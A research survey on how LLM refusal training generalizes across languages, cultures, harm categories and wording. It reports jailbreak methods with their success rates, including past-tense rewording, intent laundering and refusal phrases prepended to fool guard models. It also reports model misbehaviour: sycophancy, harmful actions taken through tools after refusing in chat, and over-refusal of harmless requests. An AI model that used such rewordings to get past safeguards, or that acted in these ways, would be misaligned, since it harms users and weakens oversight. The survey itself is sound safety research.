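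SEA-LION, a regional model, seemed safe in every language without the examples, but with them it gave hateful replies to more than half of the statements in Chinese and Tamil and only 9% in English. SeaLLM, another regional model, had trouble with Singlish and Tamil even without the examples, yet it had the second-lowest rate of unsafe answers in IndoSafety, so one regional test is a poor guide to another. GPT-4o mini did best in the first test, but it also judged the replies, which may have biased the results in its favor.

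These results can't separate the effects of culture and language, because the test doesn't pair each local statement with a generic one. The models tested also date from 2024. *How I Aligned Your Model* lists a newer set, SEA-SafeguardBench, which covers Southeast Asian cultures more broadly.

Singapore also held a red-teaming challenge that drew over 350 participants from nine countries. Such an event can uncover stereotypes and expressions that a translator in another country wouldn't think to include. But participants write their own prompts, so success rates in different languages aren't directly comparable. Aakanksha and colleagues avoided this problem by also translating their English prompts into the other languages.

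At the other extreme, *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapted training data for a guard model without any human writers. One language model separated English prompts with cultural content from generic ones. A second adapted the cultural prompts to each target culture, for example turning a request for jokes about Jews into one for jokes about Sikhs. Four models then voted on whether each adapted prompt was safe, and Google Translate put the approved ones into eight languages.

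The gain over translation alone was small. Across eight sets of test scores, the guard model averaged 82.78 with the adapted data and 81.69 with only translations. The tests may partly explain this, since MultiJail and XSafety consist mainly of translated prompts and so measure little cultural knowledge. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model that adapted the data sometimes changed only surface details, or nothing at all.

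A more basic limit is that the filter kept an adapted prompt only if its safety label matched the original's. If a harmless joke about a British king became a joke about the Thai king and the models' vote labeled it unsafe, the filter would remove it. The method can put local names into a request that was already harmful, but it screens out requests that are harmful only in the target culture, so people who know that culture have to supply them.

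### Whose norms should a refusal follow?

More local examples won't settle every case, because people who know a culture well can disagree about what a model should refuse. IndoSafety counts an answer as unsafe if it encourages part of Indonesia to break away, and its makers expect models to refuse requests for such answers. In Scotland, independence is an ordinary subject of party politics. Indonesians themselves don't all agree, and a Papuan who supports independence might see the refusal as censorship. The makers chose their categories through expert discussions and a review of earlier research, which can't establish what most Indonesians want, let alone minorities.

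One argument for universal rules is that they protect people from those with power over them. The harm may come from the majority in a community. If a panel that sets the rules for Filipino has no Badjao members, it could easily decide that contempt for the Badjao is acceptable humour. Governments may also use local standards to suppress criticism. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) cite a count by Freedom House, which monitors political rights, of at least 22 countries that require automated content moderation. They warn that such systems could be used for censorship.

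Separate rules for each language would also create practical problems. A prompt usually reveals a user's language but not their country, and Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries with different laws. Anyone could also translate a request into the language with the most permissive rules.

Supporters of local rules reply that "universal" rules also come from particular people. Much of the field's testing goes back to prompts written by American crowdworkers, whose ideas of harm have spread through translation. Imported categories can fit badly, as the Kenyan fact-checkers' low agreement on XtremeSpeech suggests. Such rules can also block legitimate questions. In an example from Lucas and colleagues, a system with Western assumptions may mistake questions about religious practice in Muslim-majority countries for extremism.

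One proposed compromise sets a universal minimum standard for the gravest harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, and lets affected communities set the limits for everything else. Developers would measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers, using each community's own policy to decide which requests are legitimate.

This compromise seems right for the extremes but treats too many harms as local. Lucas and colleagues class caste-based slurs as a local harm. The vocabulary is local, but the objection to demeaning people for the family they were born into hardly is. A universal rule and some local knowledge are enough for these slurs, as they are for "passport Germans" and the prompt about the Badjao. Communities would need to set the rule only where they disagree about what is wrong, as with separatism or insults to a monarch. In those cases, the compromise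 still needs a way to decide who speaks for a community.

Refusal training makes this harder because its effects spread, as Sailor2's did from formal Indonesian to Javanese and Sundanese. If refusals of separatist requests spread in the same way, training meant for Indonesia could make a model less willing to discuss independence for Scotland or Catalonia. Developers could check by asking the model about those movements before and after the training, in English and Catalan as well as Indonesian.

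## Do refusals reach kinds of harm that the data leave out?

The tendency of refusals to spread beyond the training examples might make a model wary of discussing Catalan independence, but it would be welcome where a dataset leaves out a whole type of harm. Every dataset leaves out some types, and its harm taxonomy largely determines which.

### How a taxonomy decides what gets collected

Developers often write or generate prompts one category at a time. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes generating prompts for specific categories based on established safety standards. The harmful training prompts in *Think Before Refusal* fall into seven groups: violent crime, hate and discrimination, privacy, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and illegal weapons. No group covers fraud or hacking, so anyone working from that list would have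 little reason to write prompts about them.

A test that uses the same list of harms as the training data can't show whether a model refuses harms missing from that list. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) makes this criticism of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The Llama Guard taxonomy grew from six categories to 13 hazards defined by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Llama Guard 3 also has a 14th category for abuse of code interpreters. But each version used one fixed definition of harm for both training and testing.

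XSafety, the test by Wang and colleagues, also has 14 categories, but they are very different. Eight are kinds of harm, such as insults and crime, and six are ways of attacking a model, such as getting it to reveal its hidden instructions. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria based the 11 categories of their CatQA test on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta (*Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, 2024).

| Taxonomy | Categories | What it covers in politics |
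|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | False information about how elections work |
| XSafety | 14 | No category |
| CatQA | 11 | "Political campaigning", including lobbying, activism and partisan commentary |

Political manipulation fits poorly into these lists. Suppose a user asks for messages that play on the fears of one group of voters but contain nothing false about how elections work. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, point out that the elections category in Llama Guard 3 excludes this kind of persuasion. A team that used Llama Guard to pick out harmful prompts could easily miss such requests. CatQA has a category that covers them, but a model that refused everything in it would also refuse many ordinary political requests.

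Child-labour exploitation is another example. It is a training category for the guard model described in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), but it has no direct equivalent in the Aegis guard-model taxonomy.

### Training with a kind of harm left out

Few good experiments remove a kind of harm from refusal training and then test whether the model refuses requests for it. The best one uses a single small model from 2023.

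In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that followed instructions but had no safety training. It gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. The harassment set excluded any example that also involved weapons, and the illegal-acts set excluded any that also involved misinformation, so that the team could test the models on those missing harms.

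Even the worst of the eight narrow models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model, so refusal clearly spread beyond the category in the training data. But that narrow model must still have answered at least a third of the requests harmfully. The narrow models were also less safe than broad models trained on the same number of examples, so variety helped independently of quantity.

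The content of the safe answers also affected how well the training carried over to kinds of harm missing from the data. A larger model had written these answers according to one of four sets of ethical principles. Models trained on consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based answers did equally well on misinformation when the training data included it, but the consequentialist model did worse than the other two when it was left out.

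A model can also give fewer harmful answers because it refuses nearly everything. López-Ávila and colleagues had this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 manipulative political requests and no other kind of harmful request.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
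| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

Unsafe answers nearly disappeared from tests about weapons, crime and other subjects absent from the training data, but the model also refused three quarters of the harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues compare this with ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same model on many kinds of harm. The ThinkSafe model gave more unsafe answers, an average of 5.6% on the three general tests, but refused only 1.2% of harmless prompts. The two projects trained for different lengths of time and may have used different test prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that training on narrow data can make a model refuse more often without teaching it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

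Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced needless refusals. In one version, benign counterparts of the political requests cut needless refusals of similar requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. In another, XSTest refusals fell to 5.2% when the model itself had answered the harmless examples, compared with 15.2% when the answers came from elsewhere. Unsafe answers on the general tests rose only modestly, so some of the spread of refusals to other harms was probably real and not just general over-refusal.

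*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined categories of harm that were scarce but not absent in the training data. The categories that each had less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 39% of the test prompts. The paper's training method reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in better-covered ones. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so the scarce categories remained worse by about the same ratio, although the paper emphasizes their larger drop in percentage points.

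### Can guard models recognize a harm they never saw?

Guard models are easier to test this way, although they only label harms and don't refuse requests. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard model trained on WildGuardMix without four randomly chosen topics. It recognized three of them about as well as a version trained on all topics, but its accuracy on copyright violations was only 62.2%. A request to reproduce a novel is harmful because of a legal rule and doesn't sound cruel or dangerous, so a model that has learned to detect cruelty and danger would miss it.

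*PolicyMem* (2026) left out one of five taxonomies at a time. AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, fell only from 0.958 to 0.930. But taxonomies overlap, so leaving out one that includes violence does not remove violence if the other four also include it. The result shows that the detector can handle a new taxonomy, which is easier than handling a new kind of harm.

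More varied training data doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), it consistently made guard models better at detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. For some other unfamiliar failures, it made no difference or made detection worse. The results in *SafeSwitch* (2025) were more encouraging. A component that makes a model refuse generalized better when trained on SORRY-Bench, a test set with unusually fine harm categories, than on TrustLLM, another test set, and best when trained on both. The paper attributes SORRY-Bench's advantage to its wider coverage, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

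### Which harms do models handle worst?

GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst XSafety results were on commonsense physical safety, where no word in the prompt is violent. In a typical question, the model must pick the unsafe way of keeping warm from two options, using antifreeze or wrapping up in a blanket. Answering correctly requires knowing what antifreeze does to people, and a refusal would be no use. The model's next-worst results were on goal hijacking, in which a misleading instruction added to the prompt diverts the model from the original question.

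Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, looked for weak categories in Anthropic's red-team transcripts. They used a clustering program to group the conversations by topic, then matched the groups to an existing taxonomy. They could reliably identify three kinds of harm, with 12,397 conversations about malicious uses, 9,907 about discrimination and hate, and only 1,713 about information hazards, which include requests for private or sensitive information. Among successful attacks, Anthropic's preference model scored the information hazards as less harmful than the other two.

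The team then gave five chatbots 667 prompts from another test. The chatbots mostly declined or argued against malicious and hateful requests, but they usually answered requests involving information hazards by claiming not to know. GPT-4 did so for 77% of these requests and declined outright for 21%. This response protects people only as long as the chatbot really doesn't know the answer. When the researchers added jailbreaks, the three chatbots tested complied most often with requests involving information hazards.

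Harandizadeh and colleagues suspect that preference models treat these harms too leniently. Their results are consistent with that, but revealing an address may be less harmful than helping with a murder, in which case the lower scores are correct. They also counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model followed the instruction, even if it did so by inventing a phone number. Most of the five chatbots' training data is secret, so the shortage of examples in Anthropic's set can't directly explain their behaviour.

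*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), whose categories come from government regulations and company policies, also found uneven refusals. Models refused hate speech most consistently and requests for advice in regulated professions much less consistently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused medical questions more reliably than legal ones. Hate speech is among the most common topics in Anthropic's transcripts. If other companies' data are similar, models may refuse hate speech more consistently partly because the data include more of it, but hate speech is also easier to recognize than legal advice that only a lawyer should give.

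### Harms without a harmful request

One of XSafety's mental-health prompts, "I feel like my life has no meaning", makes no request, and a refusal could itself do harm.

A model can also do harm by agreeing. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's opinion even when it is false or dangerous. The prompts covered 33 topics, including illegal activities and drug use, in 38 languages. For each prompt, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, instead of having it write its own. They counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply was more probable. In the table, the least-covered languages are five that instruction training almost always leaves out, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The gaps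 are the differences between these languages and high-resource ones.

| Model | Sycophancy, high-resource | Sycophancy, least-covered | Gap on dangerous topics | Gap on neutral topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 35.2% | 12.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 39.2% | 13.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 45.2% | 19.8 points | 18.2 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 55.3% | 14.2 points | 17.9 points |
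| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 56.8% | 40.9 points | 34.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 57.2% | 28.8 points | 29.0 points |

Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in the least-covered languages. The similar gaps support the narrower claim that moving to those languages does about as much damage on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. A model that hardly knows a language may be unable to tell the two replies apart, in which case it would favour agreement about half the time. The averages in these languages range from 35% to 57%, so chance may explain some of them. Chance is less likely to explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but even there a model might favour one reply because of its wording.

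Other harms arise when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. In their audit of Swahili data, Onuoha and colleagues found one resource that fitted none of their six harm categories. It belongs to a joint exercise in which an international network of government AI institutes tests whether agents can be drawn into fraud or will leak sensitive information. Kenya contributed the Swahili part. Native speakers reviewed the Swahili material and wrote some of it, so it is probably of higher quality than most translated sets. But it doesn't cover hate speech, self-harm or the other usual content harms, and a developer who knew only that an international safety test had included Swahili could easily assume that it did.

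The usual prompt sets have the opposite gap, since they leave out harm that an agent causes while carrying out an innocent request. For example, the agent might send a customer's records to the wrong person. No prompt in that conversation calls for a refusal, so adding more harmful prompts to the training data is unlikely to prevent such mistakes.

### Do refusals learned in chat hold when a model uses tools?

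A model that refuses a plainly harmful request in chat may still carry it out with a tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts in several domains. In the most extreme case, 66% of the requests refused in chat were carried out with tools. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of what it would do with tools.

The researchers also found that the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe action. But restoring the signal prevented fewer than half of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, mostly by stopping the model from using the tool at all. Something else about tool use must therefore contribute to the failures.

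*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) measured how often models start using a tool when given a harmful request. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of harmless ones, so they do screen requests before acting, but not very reliably. When they used the tool for a harmful request, 37% to 78% of their responses were harmful. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may do better.

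*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on misaligned answers about one subject in one kind of task. The misbehaviour carried over fairly easily to new subjects if the task stayed the same, but much less to new tasks. If refusals spread in the same way, those learned from chats about fraud could carry over more easily to chats about weapons than to fraud requests that involve using tools.

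### Is harm one concept to a model?

The best-known evidence that a model has a single concept of harm is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) computed it from 128 harmful prompts and tested it on ten kinds of harm, from malware to privacy violations. But the 128 prompts were randomly sampled from three general collections, so they may already have covered most of the ten. In a later test, the team excluded prompts about copyright, which the guard model was poor at recognizing.

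*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) kept categories apart more strictly. The researchers took prompts from one harm category, filtered out any that also belonged to a second, and used the rest to choose which parts of a model to remove. They then tested the model on the second category. They conclude that models produce harmful answers through a mechanism shared across harm types. This supports a common concept of harm, but producing a harmful answer and deciding to refuse a request could still depend on different parts of a model.

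There is also evidence of separate signals for particular harms. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took the internal signal for each harm category and subtracted whatever it shared with harm in general. The remainder could still trigger refusals, though its effectiveness varied among the three models tested. It also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. A model may therefore have one general concept of harm that many category-specific signals can activate, and training data that omit a category could leave its link to that concept weak.

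Results from removing refusals are similarly mixed. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two models to stop refusing requests in one domain, then tested refusals in seven domains. Refusals also fell in unrelated domains such as bias, but they fell more when the researchers targeted a domain they call "safety" than when they targeted cybersecurity. If one mechanism controlled refusals for all harms, the choice of domain should have mattered less.

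A model can also have a clear concept of harm and still not refuse harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three coding models on harmful data, after which they answered more than 96% of harmful test requests. Simple classifiers could still use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

The one-concept view is most convincing for harms that nearly anyone would recognize, such as weapons or harassment. For these, a few hundred examples of one harm reduced harmful answers about another. The view is much less convincing for copyright, financial advice or political persuasion, where one set of rules may allow a request that another forbids. Those categories probably need their own examples, including harmless requests on the same subject. A developer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on these examples than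 on more prompts about bombs.

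## Do refusals follow the meaning of a request or its wording?

A developer collecting more prompts about copyright or political persuasion also has to choose how to phrase them. The phrasing hardly matters if the model refuses based on what a request means. But a model that has learned to react to certain words and sentence forms will answer harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and refuse harmless ones that sound like its training examples.

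### The past-tense study

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether refusals follow a request's meaning or its wording, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They had a language model rewrite each request as a question about the past up to 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if any version drew a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with GPT-4 as the judge.

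| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised their success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%. Part of that increase came from allowing 20 attempts per request, but a single past-tense version succeeded 57% of the time. The final figure also depends on the judge, and was 65% when Llama 3 70B judged the same test.

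The two o1 models, which reason before they answer, did little better, though their answers often contained less specific help. A separate filter that OpenAI had put in front of them had the same weakness, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

Rewording requests in the past tense got models to answer nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but it worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the last three kinds of request contain words alarming enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. The MSafeTemp results in *How I Aligned Your Model* support this only in part. All seven models in its breakdown by harm category gave the fewest harmful answers about harassment and bullying, and on average they did badly on cybercrime. But they also did badly on misinformation, where the past tense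 worked less often.

Changing a request to the past tense can also change its meaning, however. Asking how people once did something is different from asking how to do it, and may be a question about ordinary history. The summaries of o1's reasoning often included a statement that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. In those cases the model had identified the risk, and its mistake was to include instructions in what should have been a general account.

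### Adding the missing tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is a shortage of past-tense examples in refusal training. They could not check this because the companies' data are secret, but their fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the effect of adding such examples. The 394 reworded requests in that experiment were past-tense versions of 50 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and the other 50 served as the test set. The number of refusals in the training data stayed fixed, so the second column below is calculated from the percentages they report.

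| Refusals as share of data | Ordinary conversations | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not in its training data, so it had picked up something more general than 50 specific answers. Llama 3 8B, with no extra training, had an attack success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%. Both rates were lower for the model trained on the 2% mix.

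The experiment did not include a comparison copy of the model trained on 394 refusals of direct requests, so some of the improvement could come from extra refusal training of any kind. Extra training is unlikely to be the main reason in the 2% mix, where over-refusal rose by only three points while the attack success rate fell by 50.

A bigger problem is that the harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but apparently not in tense. A model that had learned to refuse questions about how people used to do things would have done well on this test, even though it would also refuse harmless questions from historians.

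The study also suggests that refusal should carry over to another language more easily than to another tense, because a request in French has much the same representation inside the model as its English original, whereas the past-tense version must have a different one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure this, but it fits the finding that a model's middle layers group prompts by meaning, since translating a sentence preserves its meaning while changing its tense does not.

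### Do newer models still have the gap?

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, repeated the comparison with three leading models from late 2025. They wrote 60 prompts about harms in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns, and put each into several time frames in English and Hausa. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. They tested each version once on each model. The table gives the ASR in English, then in Hausa.

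| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% / 70.0% | 83.3% / 85.0% | 36.7% / 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% / 66.7% | 91.7% / 83.3% | 58.3% / 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% / 51.7% | 85.0% / 78.3% | 43.3% / 23.3% |

Across all models and both languages, the attack success rate was 60.0% for requests in the present tense, 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. Translating requests into Hausa nearly doubled GPT-5.1's rate in the present tense but barely changed it in the past tense, where the model already answered most English requests.

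The past tense clearly still mattered, but these figures probably exaggerate the danger. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to at most 1% of JailbreakBench's direct requests. The later GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 38% and 60% of Said and Sani's present-tense requests in English, which suggests that many of these requests are milder than JailbreakBench's. Some are about cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters. A newspaper could print an account of how students cheated five years ago, but a strict automated judge may have counted such answers as unsafe.

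Each figure is based on 60 prompts, so Gemini's rise in English amounts to 11 prompts. The lower rates for the future tense conflict with the 2024 results, in which questions about the future succeeded far more often than direct requests. The 2024 study allowed 20 attempts and used more serious requests, either of which could explain the difference.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that single attempts at persuasive rewording succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

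### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

A model can learn to rely on alarming words only if harmful prompts usually contain them, and in two of the most widely used test sets they do. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. Many are alarming on their own, such as "steal" and "hack". Others are ordinary words that together reveal bad intent, such as "without getting caught". The researchers argue that even unskilled criminals rarely describe their plans this way, but they have no sample of real criminals' requests for comparison, and a careless or desperate person might well be blunt.

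They also measured repetition. A program turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored every pair for similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests scored at least 0.95 against another request in the set, and more than 11% scored at least 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% of the requests had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school math problems from GSM8K. HarmBench is much more varied. At the same threshold, 16% of its requests had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of math problems.

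Some of this similarity arises because many AdvBench requests begin with the same few words, so even two requests about different crimes can score fairly high. But many requests do repeat each other. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, only 207 remained.

A test with 207 distinct requests is less precise than one with 520. At an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.3. Repeated themes also count several times, so a model that handles one common theme well gets an inflated score. The duplicates matter less when the same prompts are used to compare languages, as in the 2023 tests of GPT-4, because every language has the same duplicates. Alarming words could matter more in these comparisons. If a translator renders "hack" with a milder word, a model may answer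 a request that it would have refused in English, and the result will look like a gap between languages.

According to an automated judge, ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, refused most of the original requests but gave harmful answers to most of them once the requests were reworded to remove the alarming language and keep the harmful aim.

Golchin and Wetter infer that companies' private training data probably depend on the same kind of language as the public sets. That would explain the result, but so would the difficulty of recognizing a veiled request, which people have too. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one on blunt requests and the other on a mixture of blunt and veiled ones, and compare how often each refuses new veiled requests.

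### Paraphrases and single phrases

MSafeTemp words each request in three ways, a main version and two ordinary paraphrases. This is a gentler test than rewording a request to hide its harmful purpose. The next table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to each kind of wording. The HarmBench prompts are short, direct requests, while many of the WildGuard prompts are long and adversarial.

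| Model | HarmBench, main / paraphrased | WildGuard, main / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% / 0.3% | 0.2% / 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.6% / 4.0% | 2.5% / 3.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.4% / 5.3% | 5.1% / 6.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 11.3% / 9.4% | 9.3% / 10.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.9% / 13.3% | 9.3% / 11.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 15.0% / 11.8% | 11.7% / 15.4% |

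Paraphrasing raised the rate for all seven models on WildGuard, by up to 3.7 percentage points, but not on HarmBench. The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing a short request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing a long adversarial prompt changes how the prompt presents the request. Even the largest effect is small compared with those in the past-tense study. Models seem to mostly keep refusing when a request is rephrased in everyday ways, at least when the alarming words stay in.

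Changing only the harmful phrase had a larger effect. MSafeTemp's HarmBench-based sentences have blanks that can be filled in up to five ways. The table shows the share of these sentences that drew a harmful answer with the first filling, with at least one filling, and with all of them.

| Model | First filling | At least one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
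| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 24.2% | 1.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 12.3% | 29.9% | 2.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 34.8% | 1.4% |

For Olmo, about one sentence in three failed with some phrases and held with others.

The rest of the sentence matters too. Apertus-70B answered about 13% of these prompts harmfully. If its five answers to each sentence were independent, all five would be harmful for about one sentence in 27,000 ($0.13^5$). In fact, all five were harmful for about one in 45, so some sentences tend to draw harmful answers whatever fills the blanks.

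These results are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than they seem, because replacing one drug or target with another also changes what the user is asking for, and a model could reasonably treat some versions as worse than others. Filling the blanks with synonyms would be a better test. If a model's answers still varied as much, the wording would have to be the cause.

### Unsafe answers that sound like refusals

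In all of these cases, the link between training data and failure is partly guesswork. It is clearer for guard models, because some of their training data are public. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix is labeled "harmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are.

The likely reason is that people usually build such datasets by taking safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models that don't. Almost no answer therefore opens like a refusal and then gives harmful help, so a guard model trained on these data can score well by treating any expression of refusal as proof of safety.

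To test whether refusal wording sways guard models, the researchers added a sentence of refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers, leaving the harmful content intact. They tried three such sentences and, as a control, three that had nothing to do with refusing. The table shows how often at least one sentence changed a guard model's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Control sentence added |
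|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had classified only 67.4% of the harmful answers as harmful before the sentences were added, so the additions reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect, with a fragment of an apology changing few verdicts and a full apology with a refusal changing the most.

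The two guard models trained on Aegis2 data were hardly affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that avoid harm without a standard refusal, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting something else. WildGuardMix lacks a different kind of example, harmful answers that contain a standard refusal. The Aegis2 additions may still help by teaching a guard model that safety and refusal phrases don't always go together.

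This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the data caused the weakness. The guard models also differ in size and base model, and nobody has retrained WildGuard with the missing examples to see whether the error goes away. Size does seem to matter, since smaller versions were generally easier to fool than larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are undisclosed, also had the weakness, with rates between 6% and 18% in this test.

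Switching off a small set of internal components involved in the error partly repaired it without new data. This reduced WildGuard's rate of this error from 37.7% to 2.9%, and the model still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before. Reacting to a refusal phrase and recognizing a refusal are therefore partly separate abilities.

The error also affects research on refusal. A study that uses such a guard model as its judge may count a reply as safe when it begins by declining and then helps anyway, which makes the tested model's measured ASR too low.

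### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The opposite mistake is to refuse a harmless request because of how it sounds. XSTest groups its harmless prompts by what makes them look suspicious. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used XSTest to check the side effects of a jailbreak defence for diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply in steps instead of writing it word by word. For all three models tested, the extra refusals were concentrated in a few groups, including questions about historical events and about the privacy of public figures. A defence against jailbreaks could therefore make a model refuse a historian's harmless questions. The past-tense training experiment did not test for this risk.

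OR-Bench, another test for over-refusal, produces very different scores. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports OR-Bench scores for several models before any extra training, alongside their refusals of the harmless HarmBench-based prompts in MSafeTemp.

| Model | OR-Bench | MSafeTemp |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 83.2% | 23.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 82.6% | 10.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 4.5% |

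Olmo looks either very cautious or very permissive, depending on the test. One reason is that OR-Bench's prompts are not all harmless. A judge model classified about 20% of them as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is around 20%, not zero. By that standard, Llama's low rate is a bad sign, because a model that refused only 4.6% of all the prompts must have answered at least three quarters of the harmful ones. However, the mislabelled prompts can't explain Apertus's refusal rates above 80%.

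MSafeTemp's harmless prompts share their sentence frames with harmful ones, which makes it easier to separate wording from content. The team tested the harmless prompts in three settings: as direct requests based on HarmBench, in the more adversarial style of WildGuard, and as HarmBench-based requests inside a standard jailbreak text. The table shows how often models refused them, averaged over languages.

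| Model | Direct | Adversarial style | Inside a jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8% | 45.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 12.8% | 26.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.6% | 6.1% | 16.8% |
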